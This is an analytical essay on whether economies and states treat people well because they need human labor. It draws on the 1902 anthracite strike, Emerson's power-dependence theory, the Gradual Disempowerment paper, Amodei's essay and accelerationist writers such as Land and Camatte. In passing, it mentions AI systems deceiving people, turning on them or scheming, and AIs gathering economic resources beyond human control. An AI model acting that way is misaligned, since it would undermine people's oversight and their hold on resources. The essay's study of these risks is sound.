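# Human labor as the reason economies and states serve people

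## What it means for an institution to need people

Firms, markets and governments have always run on human work. A number of writers hold that this is the main reason they serve people as well as they do. On this view, owners and rulers need many people's labor and cooperation to get what they want, so they pay them, provide for them and, in many countries, let them vote. This report calls this view the *dependence premise*. It has drawn attention lately because artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that people now do. If the premise is right, people stand to lose not only their jobs but also the public provision and political rights that depend on their work.

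### The anthracite strike of 1902

Around 1900, most homes, factories and offices on the Atlantic seaboard of the United States burned anthracite for heat, a hard coal that gives off almost no smoke. Nearly all of it came from some 500 square miles of northeastern Pennsylvania, where a handful of coal-carrying railroads controlled the mines. The work was dangerous and the pay was bad. American Heritage's *The Coal Kings Come To Judgment* reports that 441 miners died in 1901, and describes boys of ten or eleven picking slate out of the coal for as little as 35 cents a day.

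On May 12, 1902, anthracite miners stopped work. They wanted 20 percent more pay, an eight-hour day and recognition of their union, the United Mine Workers, but the mine operators refused to negotiate. *The Coal Strike of 1902*, Grossman's history for the US Department of Labor, puts the number of strikers at 147,000. During the strike, the price of anthracite rose from six dollars a ton to 20, and in some cities to 30, according to Hannon's *Anthracite Coal Strike of 1902* (2010). President Theodore Roosevelt feared riots in the unheated cities and called both sides to Washington on October 3. The operators told him they could mine enough coal to end the shortage if the government protected the men who wanted to work.

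Pennsylvania's governor then sent the state's entire National Guard to the coalfields, which tested that promise. "But soldiers don't dig coal," Grossman writes. The miners stayed on strike and the coal did not come. Roosevelt prepared, as a last resort, to have the army take over and run the mines. Before he did, the banker J. P. Morgan pressed the operators to accept arbitration, and the strike ended on October 23, after 163 days. The commission that Roosevelt appointed gave most of the miners a 10 percent raise and a nine-hour day instead of the usual ten. The operators still refused to recognize the union, but they now had to deal with a six-man disputes board, and the employees chose half its members.

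The law was probably part of the reason the operators didn't just hire other men. From 1897 Pennsylvania made it a misdemeanor to work as an anthracite miner without a certificate, which required two years' experience in the state's mines. In *Commonwealth v. Shaleen* (1906), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man from Illinois and confirmed that the two years had to be in anthracite mines, so experience with soft coal did not count. The judges explained the rule by safety underground and did not mention the strike. Fear was another reason. Strikers attacked men who went on working and terrorized their families, and the operators blamed the shortage of hands on this. But the shortage continued after the whole National Guard had arrived, so intimidation probably can't account for all of it.

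The miners nearly lost anyway. Soft-coal miners elsewhere had voted to keep working, as their contracts required, and to send the strikers part of their wages, about $2.6 million over 16 weeks. The first money arrived later than the newspapers had led the strikers to expect. John Mitchell, the union's president, later wrote that the strike would have collapsed if the operators had reopened the mines at that moment and invited the men back. The operators didn't, apparently because they didn't know how close they were to winning.

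### Leverage

What the miners had was *leverage*, the power to win something by being able to withhold what another party needs. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the idea a general form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treats power as a feature of a relation between two parties, so that "X has power" means little until someone adds "over whom". One party depends on another more heavily the more it wants something the other can provide, and less heavily the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere, counting what the alternative would cost. Power is then the other side's dependence:

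$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

A's power over B, meaning the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, equals B's dependence on A. Emerson says only whether each of the two factors raises or lowers dependence, and treats how they combine as an empirical question.

This fits the coal strike fairly well. The cities wanted heat more as winter approached, and they had few other ways to get it, as the price of soft coal also rose quickly. But the miners also needed wages, and in August they almost gave in first. Some of them had alternatives. About 30,000 strikers soon left the region, and 8,000 to 10,000 of those went back to Europe.

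It also helps explain why the miners were miserable before the strike even though the operators had always needed miners. No operator needed any particular miner, so a man who complained alone was easy to replace. Emerson lists denying the strong party its alternatives as one way for a weak party to improve its position, and weak parties do this by forming coalitions, as the miners did with their union. The dependence premise therefore concerns the need for people as a group, which gives them leverage only if they can act together and hold out for long enough.

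People can also lose this kind of leverage without anyone defeating them. By the middle of the century oil and gas had replaced anthracite, and the miners lost whatever power their work had given them over the householders who had burned it. American Heritage describes boarded-up collieries and a region that most of its younger men had left. The miners' children moved to New York and New Jersey to look for work, which they could do because the rest of the economy still needed workers.

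### The premise, and what machines would do to it

The dependence premise raises the question of what would happen if there were nowhere else to go because machines could do the work in New York and New Jersey as well. Stating that question properly requires three more terms.

*Capital* is machines, buildings, software and money used to produce more wealth. The shafts, pumps and railroads of the anthracite region were capital, and for five months in 1902 they earned very little because people refused to work them. Marxist and accelerationist writers also use the word for the process of putting wealth into production to make more wealth, then putting that back in. The *labor share* is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. If capital could run without workers, that fraction could in principle fall toward zero, and the income would go to whoever owned the capital. The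 *franchise* is the right to vote.

The premise becomes contentious when applied to the vote, which appears to give people leverage that does not depend on having a job. The anthracite miners benefited from this leverage when they struck for six weeks just before the presidential election of 1900. The Republican senator Marcus Hanna, who was managing William McKinley's campaign, got the operators to post a pay increase because he feared a coal strike would hurt the party at the polls. On this view, people who lose their wages to machines will simply vote themselves a share of what the machines produce.

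Defenders of the premise reply that the right to vote itself depends on people being needed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that an economy cannot run without the mass of its people, and that if they lose that leverage, the social contract behind democracy "may stop working". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, writing that the fit between social systems and human interests has been "stable only because of the necessity of human participation".

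The claim that institutions' need for people "backstopped" good treatment is weaker than the claim that institutions treat people well "only" because they need them. A backstop is what remains when other protections fail, so the weaker claim allows that law, habit, religion and ordinary decency are usually what make institutions treat people well. The stronger claim gives them a much smaller role. Evidence that rulers sometimes gave way because they needed people would be enough for the weaker claim, but the stronger one also requires evidence that institutions tend to turn against people or neglect them once the need is gone.

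An opposing view is that the powerful look after the weak because they think they ought to. In 1902 George Baer, the president of the largest coal railroad, assured a correspondent that the laboring man would be protected by the Christian men of property to whom God had given control of the country's business, and not by agitators. Newspapers and union men ridiculed the letter, and Baer later denied having written it. The coal strike offers little support for his view. It also doesn't suggest that the public was especially generous. Hannon cites the historian Robert Wiebe, who found that few people outside organized labor gave to the strike fund and that the miners' sufferings "simply did not matter to a large majority". People were moved instead by the prospect of a winter without coal.

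### Two camps

Some writers ask what happens when economies and states no longer need human labor. Among them are the accelerationists, a loose family of theorists who argue that people should speed up capitalist and technological change instead of resisting it. The best known of them on this subject is the British philosopher Nick Land, who expected capital to outgrow its need for human beings. Some accelerationists welcomed this.

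The other camp is mostly AI risk researchers, including Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors. They fear the same event, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. In it, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without a sudden takeover.

### Five ways of being needed

An institution needs people when those who run it or profit from it want something they cannot get unless other people cooperate. The need is theirs, because a state or a market has no wants of its own. This need for people takes at least five forms.

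- As workers. Somebody has to dig the coal. Kulveit and colleagues put the labor share in the United States at around 60 percent of national output, and say it has stayed near that level for over a century.
- As buyers. Firms need customers, and household spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy by the same authors' figures. Since most households get their money from wages, this need is tangled up with the need for workers.
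- As taxpayers. Governments have to get their revenue from someone. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Kulveit gives this as one of two reasons why states need citizens, the other being that citizens fight.
- As soldiers and officials. A ruler's orders take effect only if people carry them out, and those people can refuse. Amodei worries that one person or a small group could some day command an army of drones "without needing any other humans to cooperate".
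- As a population able to strike or revolt. Here rulers need people to stay calm, or at least to keep turning up. A strike works by withdrawing labor, so it presumably loses its force if nobody needs the labor. A riot doesn't have that weakness. The people Roosevelt feared in 1902 were the mines' customers, freezing in the cities, and they could have rioted whether or not they had jobs.

A government can stop needing people in one of these ways and still need them in another. Governments that live on oil revenue are the usual example. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes, and he expects the same of states that run their economies and armies on AI. How well the history of oil states supports him is disputed. But even a government that collects no taxes needs soldiers and police who will obey it, and it has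 to worry about crowds in the capital. Conversely, during the coal strike, the governor of Pennsylvania had all the soldiers he could use, and they turned out when called, but he was still short of miners.

This matters for any forecast about AI, because machines are unlikely to take over all of these roles at once. If software did most of the paid work but the army was still human, soldiers would have a great deal of leverage and office workers very little. If the army were automated first, workers could still strike, but a government that wanted to suppress the strike would no longer have to worry about whether its troops would obey. It's not obvious which order would be worse for most people, and treating "being needed" as one quantity that falls smoothly to zero hides the difference.

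Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, wrote near the end of his career that the 1902 strike had made the miners "not merely human machines to produce coal but men and citizens". He had an interest in saying so, and the operators would have told it differently. But his remark, published about a century before *Gradual Disempowerment*, already contains the dependence premise that workers gain the standing of citizens from their power to stop work. This raises the question of who first stated the mechanism in full, including the role of machines, and whether those who now fear it took it from those who looked forward to it. A harder question is whether history shows that people got their wages, votes and protections because someone needed them, and what became of people whom nobody needed.

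## The gradual disempowerment argument, step by step

In January 2025 Kulveit and five colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that gave the fear its name. Earlier writers on catastrophic AI risk had mostly discussed the danger that someone might use AI to do great harm, for instance with a new biological weapon, or that an AI system might suddenly turn on people, perhaps after deceiving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that requires neither.

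They build the argument from six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as governments and markets, are "fairly aligned" with people. They mostly reward and produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence get weaker, and the results might drift away from what people want.
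4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may be better than people at going after those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in another worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps the ability to feed themselves.

In AI research, "aligned" usually means that an AI system does what its designers or users intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies the term to whole societies, and so argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Factory robots could follow the owner's instructions perfectly, and so be aligned in the usual sense, while the people who used to work in the factory are still out of a job.

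The second and third claims contain the dependence premise. The claim about harmful rewards would hold without it, since a casino could use AI to keep gamblers at the tables longer even if it employed as many people as it does now.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses coffee as its example for the economy. Many people want coffee and will pay for it, so farmers grow it, shippers carry it across oceans and shops open early to sell it. None of them has to care about the people who drink it. Customers who dislike one shop's coffee can go to another, and the first shop has to improve or lose money. This is *explicit control*, in which people act on what they want and sellers have to respond.

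*Implicit alignment* works without any such choice. The farmers, dockworkers and baristas are people too, so a coffee company has to offer terms they will accept, and it loses money if they fall ill, quit or strike. Their households then spend part of the wages on coffee. The company ends up serving people because it needs them, whether or not its owners intend it.

Now suppose that machines grow, ship and brew the coffee. Customers can still choose between shops as long as they have money. But if machines replaced workers across the whole economy, most people would lose their wages, and with them their power as customers. So people's explicit control over the economy depends partly on implicit alignment, and they would lose much of that control if implicit alignment disappeared.

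The argument about states is similar. Citizens control the state explicitly by voting, and its need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials implicitly aligns it with their interests. Kulveit and colleagues write that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

But the link between work and power is looser here than it is in the coffee market. People who lose their wages soon have less to spend, without anyone doing anything further. They keep their votes, though, and lose political influence only if somebody cancels elections, ignores the results or changes what voters want. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could help with the last of these, because it might give states "unprecedented influence over human culture and behavior" and make it harder for people to act together. That may be right, but it is a prediction about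 what powerful people would choose to do, whereas the drop in spending follows almost automatically from lost wages.

Culture depends on people in a similar way, because people have so far made nearly all the stories, songs and arguments that spread. If AI came to write, perform and keep people company, the authors expect that what spreads would have less to do with what is good for people.

They add that implicit alignment is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". This also limits the evidence for it, since there has never been a society that runs without human work to compare with those that depend on it. History offers only partial cases, such as governments that didn't need their citizens' taxes, or groups of people whose work nobody wanted.

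### Why owners and officials would replace people

Most employers don't hate their workers, and most officials don't want to make citizens powerless. CBS News illustrates why this might not protect people with an imaginary hammer company. Its owner has happy, well-paid staff and has known their families for years. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers all night for far less money, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. The owner can replace his staff or go out of business. If he keeps them out of loyalty, they lose their jobs a little later, when the factory closes.

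In 1902 George Baer promised that Christian men of property would look after the laboring man. Competition is a more serious objection to that promise than doubt about his sincerity. Even if every owner started out sincere, the market would gradually move business to any who stopped looking after their workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on decision-makers "at all levels", in government and culture as well as business, and write that those who resist it "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

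That seems more convincing for some institutions than for others. A hammer company with higher costs than its competitors can disappear within a few years, but governments almost never do. A country that kept human judges and tax officials might have slower courts and a more expensive tax office, but its neighbors would not take it over for that reason. Governments do face this kind of competition in war. As CBS News describes it, if one army lets AI make decisions in battle, its enemies will feel pressure to do the same, because the side that relies more on humans will be slower. So competition would probably push people out of hammer factories and armies well before it pushed them out of courtrooms.

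A rule that binds every competitor would also remove the pressure. If no hammer company could fire its staff, owners who wanted to keep theirs would not be at a disadvantage for doing so. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), the researchers discuss requirements for human oversight, limits on what AI may decide alone in selected areas, and taxes on the revenue AI generates. They accept that such rules could sacrifice some of AI's benefits, tempt companies to evade the rules, and work less well unless many countries adopt them. A hammer company might survive a national rule, for example, but not imports from a country without one.

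Going back could become harder with time. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practicing a skill lose it and come to rely on the system that replaced them. If something then goes wrong, nobody is left who can fix it. Researchers have seen much milder effects in workplaces so far. According to EconoTimes, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies and reported in April 2026 that workers were spending more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent pattern in how this changed the skills that jobs required.

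### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The authors distinguish losing influence from becoming poor. In *relative disempowerment*, people command a smaller share of wealth and influence than before, although they may live better than they ever have. In *absolute disempowerment*, they become less able to get what they need.

Suppose an economy's output grows by a factor $g$, while the share that people command falls from nearly everything to a fraction $s$. People then have about $s \times g$ times what they used to have. With made-up numbers, if output grows a hundredfold and people keep 5 percent of it, they are five times richer but control a twentieth of the economy. If output grows tenfold and they keep 5 percent, they have half of what they had.

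Some people would happily take the first outcome. Ezra Klein, in a New York Times analysis summarized in Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, describes a trade in which people get cheap energy, new medicines and entertainment but give up their leading role in industry, science and government. Jacob Coxon, a whistleblower who has filed complaints at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Jon Stewart about a similar future with no jobs, high universal incomes, and automated production whose profits go to everyone. He called it a utopia and said he believed in it.

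Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the comfortable outcome may not last. A growing economy doesn't make everything cheaper at the same rate. Food, housing and clean air take land and energy, which machines can use too. The authors point out that human flourishing "requires substantial resources in global terms". People who command a twentieth of the economy could be outbid for farmland even while entertainment costs almost nothing. If they have also lost their political influence, they may not be able to stop this. The authors argue that losing influence could in this way lead to human extinction.

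That last step works only if the owners or systems in control of the other 95 percent want what people need to live on, and no constraint, such as property rights or public charity, holds them back. The authors think this is plausible, but as EconoTimes notes, they present a scenario without giving a probability or timetable.

### Why the state might not step in

If wages disappeared, the natural remedy would be for the state to tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would save people. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have reasons to oppose such taxes and growing sums to fight them with. The authors expect them to spend this money on influencing both politicians and public opinion. If the companies succeeded, they would replace people faster and have still more money. The tobacco industry, which the authors mention, is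 an example of an industry using its profits to influence politics and culture.

Even if a government adopts the remedy of paying everyone an income from taxes on AI companies, it then depends on those companies for its revenue. In Emerson's terms, citizens now depend more on the government, because their money comes from it, and the government depends less on them. The payments could continue for a long time, but the people receiving them would have lost one of their main ways of making a government keep paying.

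If trouble in the economy can spread to the state, though, a healthy state can also repair trouble in the economy. In 1902 the miners got their raise after President Theodore Roosevelt stepped in, and voters could presumably pass a tax on machines now, while they still have jobs and influence, and make it hard for a later government to touch. A defender of the argument could answer that Roosevelt acted because the cities needed coal and the country needed miners. Whether one system can rescue people from another therefore depends largely on how much of their good treatment comes from being needed.

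### How strong is the premise?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) have worded the link between alignment and the need for people in three ways, which support very different forecasts. The summary on their website has the strongest wording, "only because". In the part of the paper on states, they write that the need for people creates "the majority" of the alignment. In the abstract of *Position*, the version for a machine learning conference, they write that implicit alignment with human preferences will "often arise" from reliance on people.

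If economies and states treat people well only because they need them, the good treatment ends when the need does. Constitutions, courts and welfare offices would not protect anyone for long after that, and the only defense would be to keep people necessary. One clear case of a society that steadily looked after people it didn't need, with nothing to gain from it, would be strong evidence against this version of the argument. This version is also hard to reconcile with the authors' second claim, that voting and buying are a separate way of keeping systems aligned. They can reconcile the two only by arguing that voting and buying also depend on people being necessary. That is largely true of buying, but whether it is true of voting is the point in dispute.

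If the need for people is the main cause of their good treatment, losing it could remove most or all of their protection, depending on how the causes combine. Suppose need accounts for 70 points of good treatment out of 100, and law, habit and conscience account for the other 30. If the causes add up, losing the need leaves 30 points, which might be a bearable life. But law and habit may only work because of the threat of angry workers and unpaid taxes. In that case the causes multiply, and losing the need leaves nothing. The word "majority" doesn't settle which case is true, and that matters more for how bad things could get than whether need is the main cause.

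If the need for human labor is one of several reasons that economies and states serve people, losing it would make people less safe but leave other protections in place, and people would have reason to strengthen those while they could. This is enough to support the third of the six claims, that outcomes "might drift". The conclusion that people could lose everything also requires showing that the other protections would fail.

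In the website summary, the authors write that alignment has been "stable" only because of the need for people. They may mean only that this need keeps good treatment from wearing away, which is close to Amodei's idea of a backstop. This claim is more plausible than the first version but harder to test, because a country that treated people it didn't need well for 40 years could still stop, so those 40 years wouldn't refute it.

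Kulveit and colleagues concede that the need for people has often failed to protect them. They write that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide, all in societies that ran on human labor. These cases don't refute the premise, which is that people are treated well only if they are needed, not that being needed guarantees good treatment. The authors even count the cases in their favor, because people kept some influence over systems that relied on them, and those systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. But the collapse could come long after the victims were dead, and sometimes a foreign army ended the regime.

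The concession weakens the strong versions more than the authors acknowledge. Every government in history has needed people's work, but some were fairly decent and others were murderous, and a need they all shared can't explain the difference. Some governments may have needed people more than others did, and some populations may have been better able to act together, as the miners could once they had a union. But law, beliefs and the character of particular rulers probably explain some of the difference too, and the "only because" version leaves them out.

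### How the argument spread

The conference version appeared in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. "Position" marks a paper that argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good, published an article on the subject by Cody Fenwick (2025). He stressed that people could lose control even if researchers stopped AI systems from scheming. By October 2026 the argument had reached general news outlets, including CBS News, and Klein was warning of a "gradual loss of control" in the New York Times.

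Amodei, whose company builds some of the most capable AI systems, is probably the most prominent person to state the dependence premise. He does so in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. Under the heading "Economic concentration of power", after the sentence about democracy and its backstop, Amodei says that he needn't go into detail because others have written about this, and that he worries it is already starting to happen. He doesn't name the others, so the passage is not evidence that he took the idea from the 2025 paper.

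Amodei's version differs from theirs in who ends up with the power. He discusses the loss of control to AI systems elsewhere in the essay, but here he fears that a few very rich people will control government policy while ordinary citizens, without economic leverage, have no influence. As evidence, he compares the fortunes of John D. Rockefeller and Elon Musk. Rockefeller's came to about 2 percent of American output, which would be some $600 billion today, and Amodei puts Musk's at roughly $700 billion. He adds that spending on AI data centers already accounts for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the interests of large technology companies to those of the government. This evidence shows that wealth is concentrated, but it doesn't show that citizens have lost influence because the economy needs them less. Rockefeller's fortune grew when American industry needed enormous numbers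 of workers.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi thinks Amodei should worry more about wealth and influence passing to AIs than about their concentration among humans. If AI systems far more capable than people took part in the economy, he argues, they would soon control a growing share of its resources. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, it also matters little which humans are nominally in charge, because competition would push all of them to hand decisions over to AIs.

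Some of Amodei's remedies assume that goodwill toward workers can last after their work is no longer needed. He suggests that companies may be able to keep paying employees long after they have stopped providing economic value in the traditional sense, and says Anthropic is considering what it could do for its own. A company that earns far more than its rivals could afford this, but the owner of the hammer company couldn't. Amodei also wants heavier taxes on the rich, and warns billionaires that if they don't support them, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". A mob that can impose a tax still has power over the rich, but by his own account its members may have lost their economic leverage by then. He must be assuming that votes or riots would still frighten a government that no longer needed their work.

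## The accelerationist argument that capital will outgrow human beings

Amodei and *Gradual Disempowerment* discuss what happens to people once machines do the work. Accelerationists start from the same event but ask what happens to capital. They argue, roughly, that owners have used human labor to make wealth grow, that owners need less of this labor as machines improve, and that eventually nobody, including the owners, will be able to make the growth serve human purposes. This supposed process is called the *autonomization of capital*.

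The argument that capital will outgrow human beings can mean that people lose control over capital or that capital can grow without them. The first can be true without the second. No farmer controls the price of wheat, for instance, but there would be no wheat market without farmers. Several of the writers below argue that people lose control, but write as if they had also shown that people are no longer needed.

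Accelerationists also write about capital as though it were alive and trying to escape, but most of their argument doesn't depend on this metaphor. They argue that owners must keep investing in whatever makes the most profit or lose customers to competitors who do. The preferences of owners, workers and governments therefore matter less and less.

In *#ACCELERATE#*, an anthology of the main accelerationist texts, Mackay and Avanessian describe accelerationism as a heresy on the political left. Most radicals protested against capitalism or waited for it to collapse, but accelerationists wanted it to uproot people from inherited habits and loyalties faster.

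### Profit made by machines

Later accelerationists most often quote a passage from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. It follows a discussion of the source of profit, which in Marx's theory is *surplus value*, the difference between the value workers add to a product and what their employer pays them. Maurice Clavel, a French writer, had asked Marxist economists how this could still be true when machines were plainly doing more and more of the production and the worker had moved from the middle of the process to its edge.

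Deleuze and Guattari argue that surplus value comes from human labor and also from equipment and the technical knowledge built into it. They call the second kind *machinic surplus value* and say it grows with automation. If they are right, owners could in principle keep making a profit with very few workers. Many Marxists reject this idea because they hold that only human labor creates value.

But Deleuze and Guattari don't conclude that capital will outgrow people, and they say that human surplus value remains decisive even in the most industrialized sectors. As they describe it, firms in rich countries automate while firms in poor countries exploit their workers harder, in modern factories and plantations that sell to the rest of the world. They also argue that owners adopt an invention only if it will cut costs enough to raise profits, and otherwise keep the old equipment. That is why,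 they write, the Industrial Revolution combined rapid invention with a great deal of obsolete machinery. AI forecasters often don't consider whether a machine that can do someone's job is worth buying.

They also explain why workers sometimes win concessions. They compare capitalism to a set of rules to which its managers can always add another. If unions demand a rule that favors wage earners, the managers can grant it and profits will continue alongside the higher wages. The settlement of 1902 fits this fairly well, since the miners got a raise and a disputes board while the railroads kept the mines. The same strike could succeed both because owners can afford the concession, as this account holds, and because they have no choice, as the dependence premise holds.

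In a famous passage, Deleuze and Guattari ask what a revolutionary should do. They mention the economist Samir Amin's advice that poor countries withdraw from the world market, then ask whether people should perhaps go the other way and "accelerate the process". The process is *deterritorialization*, the loosening of people, goods and knowledge from the places, customs and rules that used to hold them. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a study of Land's philosophy, points out that by 1980 Deleuze and Guattari were warning that deterritorialization can also do harm, and that Land dismissed the warning.

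### Camatte and the capital that ran away

In *The Wandering of Humanity*, published a year after *Anti-Oedipus*, the French Marxist Jacques Camatte (1973) argued that capital had already escaped, and he mourned it. He begins from the point that capital's owners originally needed people to sell them their labor for wages, which gave workers a possible hold over capital. Over time each product came to contain much less labor, and workers themselves changed. Marx had remarked that a worker who is spending money can't be told apart from any other customer. In an extract that Mackay and Avanessian reprint, Camatte argues that the working class lost its power to oppose anything by dissolving in this way into the general public of consumers.

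Marx expected misery to drive workers to revolt. In the chapter *Growth of Productive Forces; Domestication of Human Beings*, Camatte replies that capitalism absorbed its crises and gave workers a social cushion. He calls the result domestication. Borrowing a phrase from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, he writes that capital "has run away" and that human beings no longer control it.

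Camatte dates capital's escape from human control to fascism, the left-wing popular fronts of the 1930s and the New Deal, when factories and armies were using people by the million. So on his account capital escaped while it needed as much human labor as ever, and he says explicitly that it still has to call on people's activity and creativity. His argument therefore supports the claim that capital can become independent of human control, but not that it can become independent of human labor.

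His forecasts also keep people in use. Apart from the destruction of humanity, which he says nobody can rule out, he imagines three futures and expects them to mix:

- Machines run everything and people are accessories, though they keep some executive role.
- People themselves become perfectly programmable, which makes automation unnecessary, since they will do whatever the system requires.
- People get everything they desire, normal or not, but satisfaction always lies a little ahead of them, and their pursuit of it keeps the whole thing going.

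Camatte adds that free goods are possible. Each person could receive a fixed quantity of products, perhaps in return for some prescribed activity, and "such a despotism would be more powerful than the present one". People would then wish they had money again, because money at least let them choose. He feared a world in which this provision never stopped, whereas the usual worry about a state that pays everyone an income is that it might stop paying.

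Camatte's account is weakest on how people could escape capital. If domestication has gone as far as he says, it's hard to see who would resist. He raises the same problem with Marx, asking how destroyed human beings could rebel. He nevertheless rejects fatalism and hopes that people will break with everything class society has produced, including its technology. Mackay and Avanessian object that this hope depends on a human essence that, by his own analysis, capital has already remade. They add that he strongly influenced anarcho-primitivists, who want to abandon industrial civilization.

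### Land's loop

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, welcomed what Camatte saw as a disaster. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) gives the shortest statement of the mechanism, which rests on the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When the room gets too warm, it turns the heating off, so the temperature stays near one point. In positive feedback, the output of a process makes the process stronger, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum becomes a howl. Land holds that commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop, in which sales pay for better technology, better technology brings more sales, and nothing inside the loop stops it.

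Land doesn't put numbers on this, but a made-up bakery shows how the loop would affect wages. The bakery sells $100,000 of bread a year, spends $30,000 on flour and rent and $60,000 on wages, and keeps $10,000 as profit. Suppose every dollar its owner spends on machines cuts the wage bill by 50 cents in each later year, and she spends all her profit on machines.

| Year | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|
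| 1 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $55,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $47,500 | $22,500 |
| 4 | $36,250 | $33,750 |
| 5 | $19,375 | $50,625 |
| 6 | $0 | $70,000 |

If the owner reinvests a fraction $s$ of her profit, and each dollar of machinery saves $a$ dollars a year, profit grows by the same factor every year:

$$\pi_{t+1} = (1 + s\,a)\,\pi_t$$

Here $s$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.5, so profit grows by half each year. Little seems to change at first, and then the last third of the payroll disappears in one year.

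The loop in the example depends only on replacing people, so it stops in year 6, when there are no wages left to save. To keep growing, the owner would have to find cheaper flour, new products or more customers. Rivals would also buy the same machines, and as they cut their prices, much of the saving would go to people who buy bread. If every firm replaced its workers, it isn't clear who would have the money to buy the bread.

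Land gets past the point where wages run out by supposing that the machines improve themselves. In "Teleoplexy" (2014), an essay in the Mackay and Avanessian anthology, he borrows the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that accumulation means diverting resources from present consumption into better equipment. He then imagines a price system that steers money into automation, then into machines that copy and improve themselves, and finally into an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI. Tuomas quotes him saying in an interview that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process. This adds a large assumption to the idea of a profit loop, which does not imply that machines will learn to design better machines.

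The acceleration needs something extra as well. With a constant $a$, profit doubles at regular intervals forever, which is fast growth but never a singularity. For that, each round of investment has to pay better than the last. In "Meltdown", a talk from 1994, Land, in *Fanged Noumena*, lists thresholds through which he says history is passing: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The gaps between them are 256 years, 128, 64, 32 and so on, each exactly half of the one before. Such a series adds up to a fixed date:

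$$1500 + 256 + 128 + 64 + \dots = 1500 + 512 = 2012$$

The even spacing strongly suggests that Land chose the years to fit an arithmetic pattern rather than historical events. No meltdown occurred in 2012. The editors of *Fanged Noumena* describe his later pieces as "theory-fictions". "Meltdown", which is full of science fiction, may never have been a literal forecast, in which case it isn't evidence for one.

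### What Land says about workers

People often cite Land on this subject, but he writes little about labor. "Meltdown" has one paragraph on how business treats technology as a substitute for human activity that it counts as a wage cost, and Land reused the paragraph almost word for word in "Meat" (1995). Nearby, in his bluntest line on human usefulness, he calls man something for capital to overcome, "a problem, drag". "Teleoplexy" doesn't discuss wages or workers. The 2017 introduction mentions the working class only in a quotation from Marx, though Land writes there of capital that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

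"Machinic Desire" (1993) makes a philosophical argument. Following Deleuze and Guattari, Land argues that the human who seems to be producing is only the visible agent of production, a machine part that the process itself makes. This is closer to a claim about which level of description is the real one. It isn't about employment, and someone could accept it in a year of full employment.

When Land does write about work, he describes people merging with machines more than losing their jobs to them. Workers first used pedals and levers, then kept pace with the production line, and then moved into computer-run environments that detect tiny adjustments in their behavior and turn them into profit. He calls the resulting worker a *cyborg*, part organism and part machine. Investors do little better in his account, since they gain from this process only by doing what it requires.

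In these passages Land describes machinery that might end the need for people, but he never states the dependence premise, that people have had wages, votes and protection because firms and governments needed them. He treats wages as an expense and the body as a source of value to extract.

### Politics as a brake

Land thinks politics holds capital back. In "Teleoplexy" he calls modernity an explosion and government the attempt to control it, much as a governor keeps a steam engine from running too fast. He counts central banking and demands for social justice as corrections of the same kind. He earlier called these restraints the "Human Security System", which included the family and the nation as well as the state.

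Land explains the welfare state very differently from Kulveit and colleagues. In "Meltdown" he says that the economy slipped out of capitalists' control in the late nineteenth century, and that fascism and social democracy were both allergic reactions to this, which fell into crisis in the 1980s. Camatte reads the 1930s the opposite way, counting the New Deal among the steps by which capital took over. Deleuze and Guattari say that government spending, above all on armies, helped firms by absorbing output that nobody would otherwise have bought, and that it took a war to accomplish what the New Deal had failed to. Neither Land, Camatte, nor Deleuze and Guattari treat social protection as something that citizens won by being useful.

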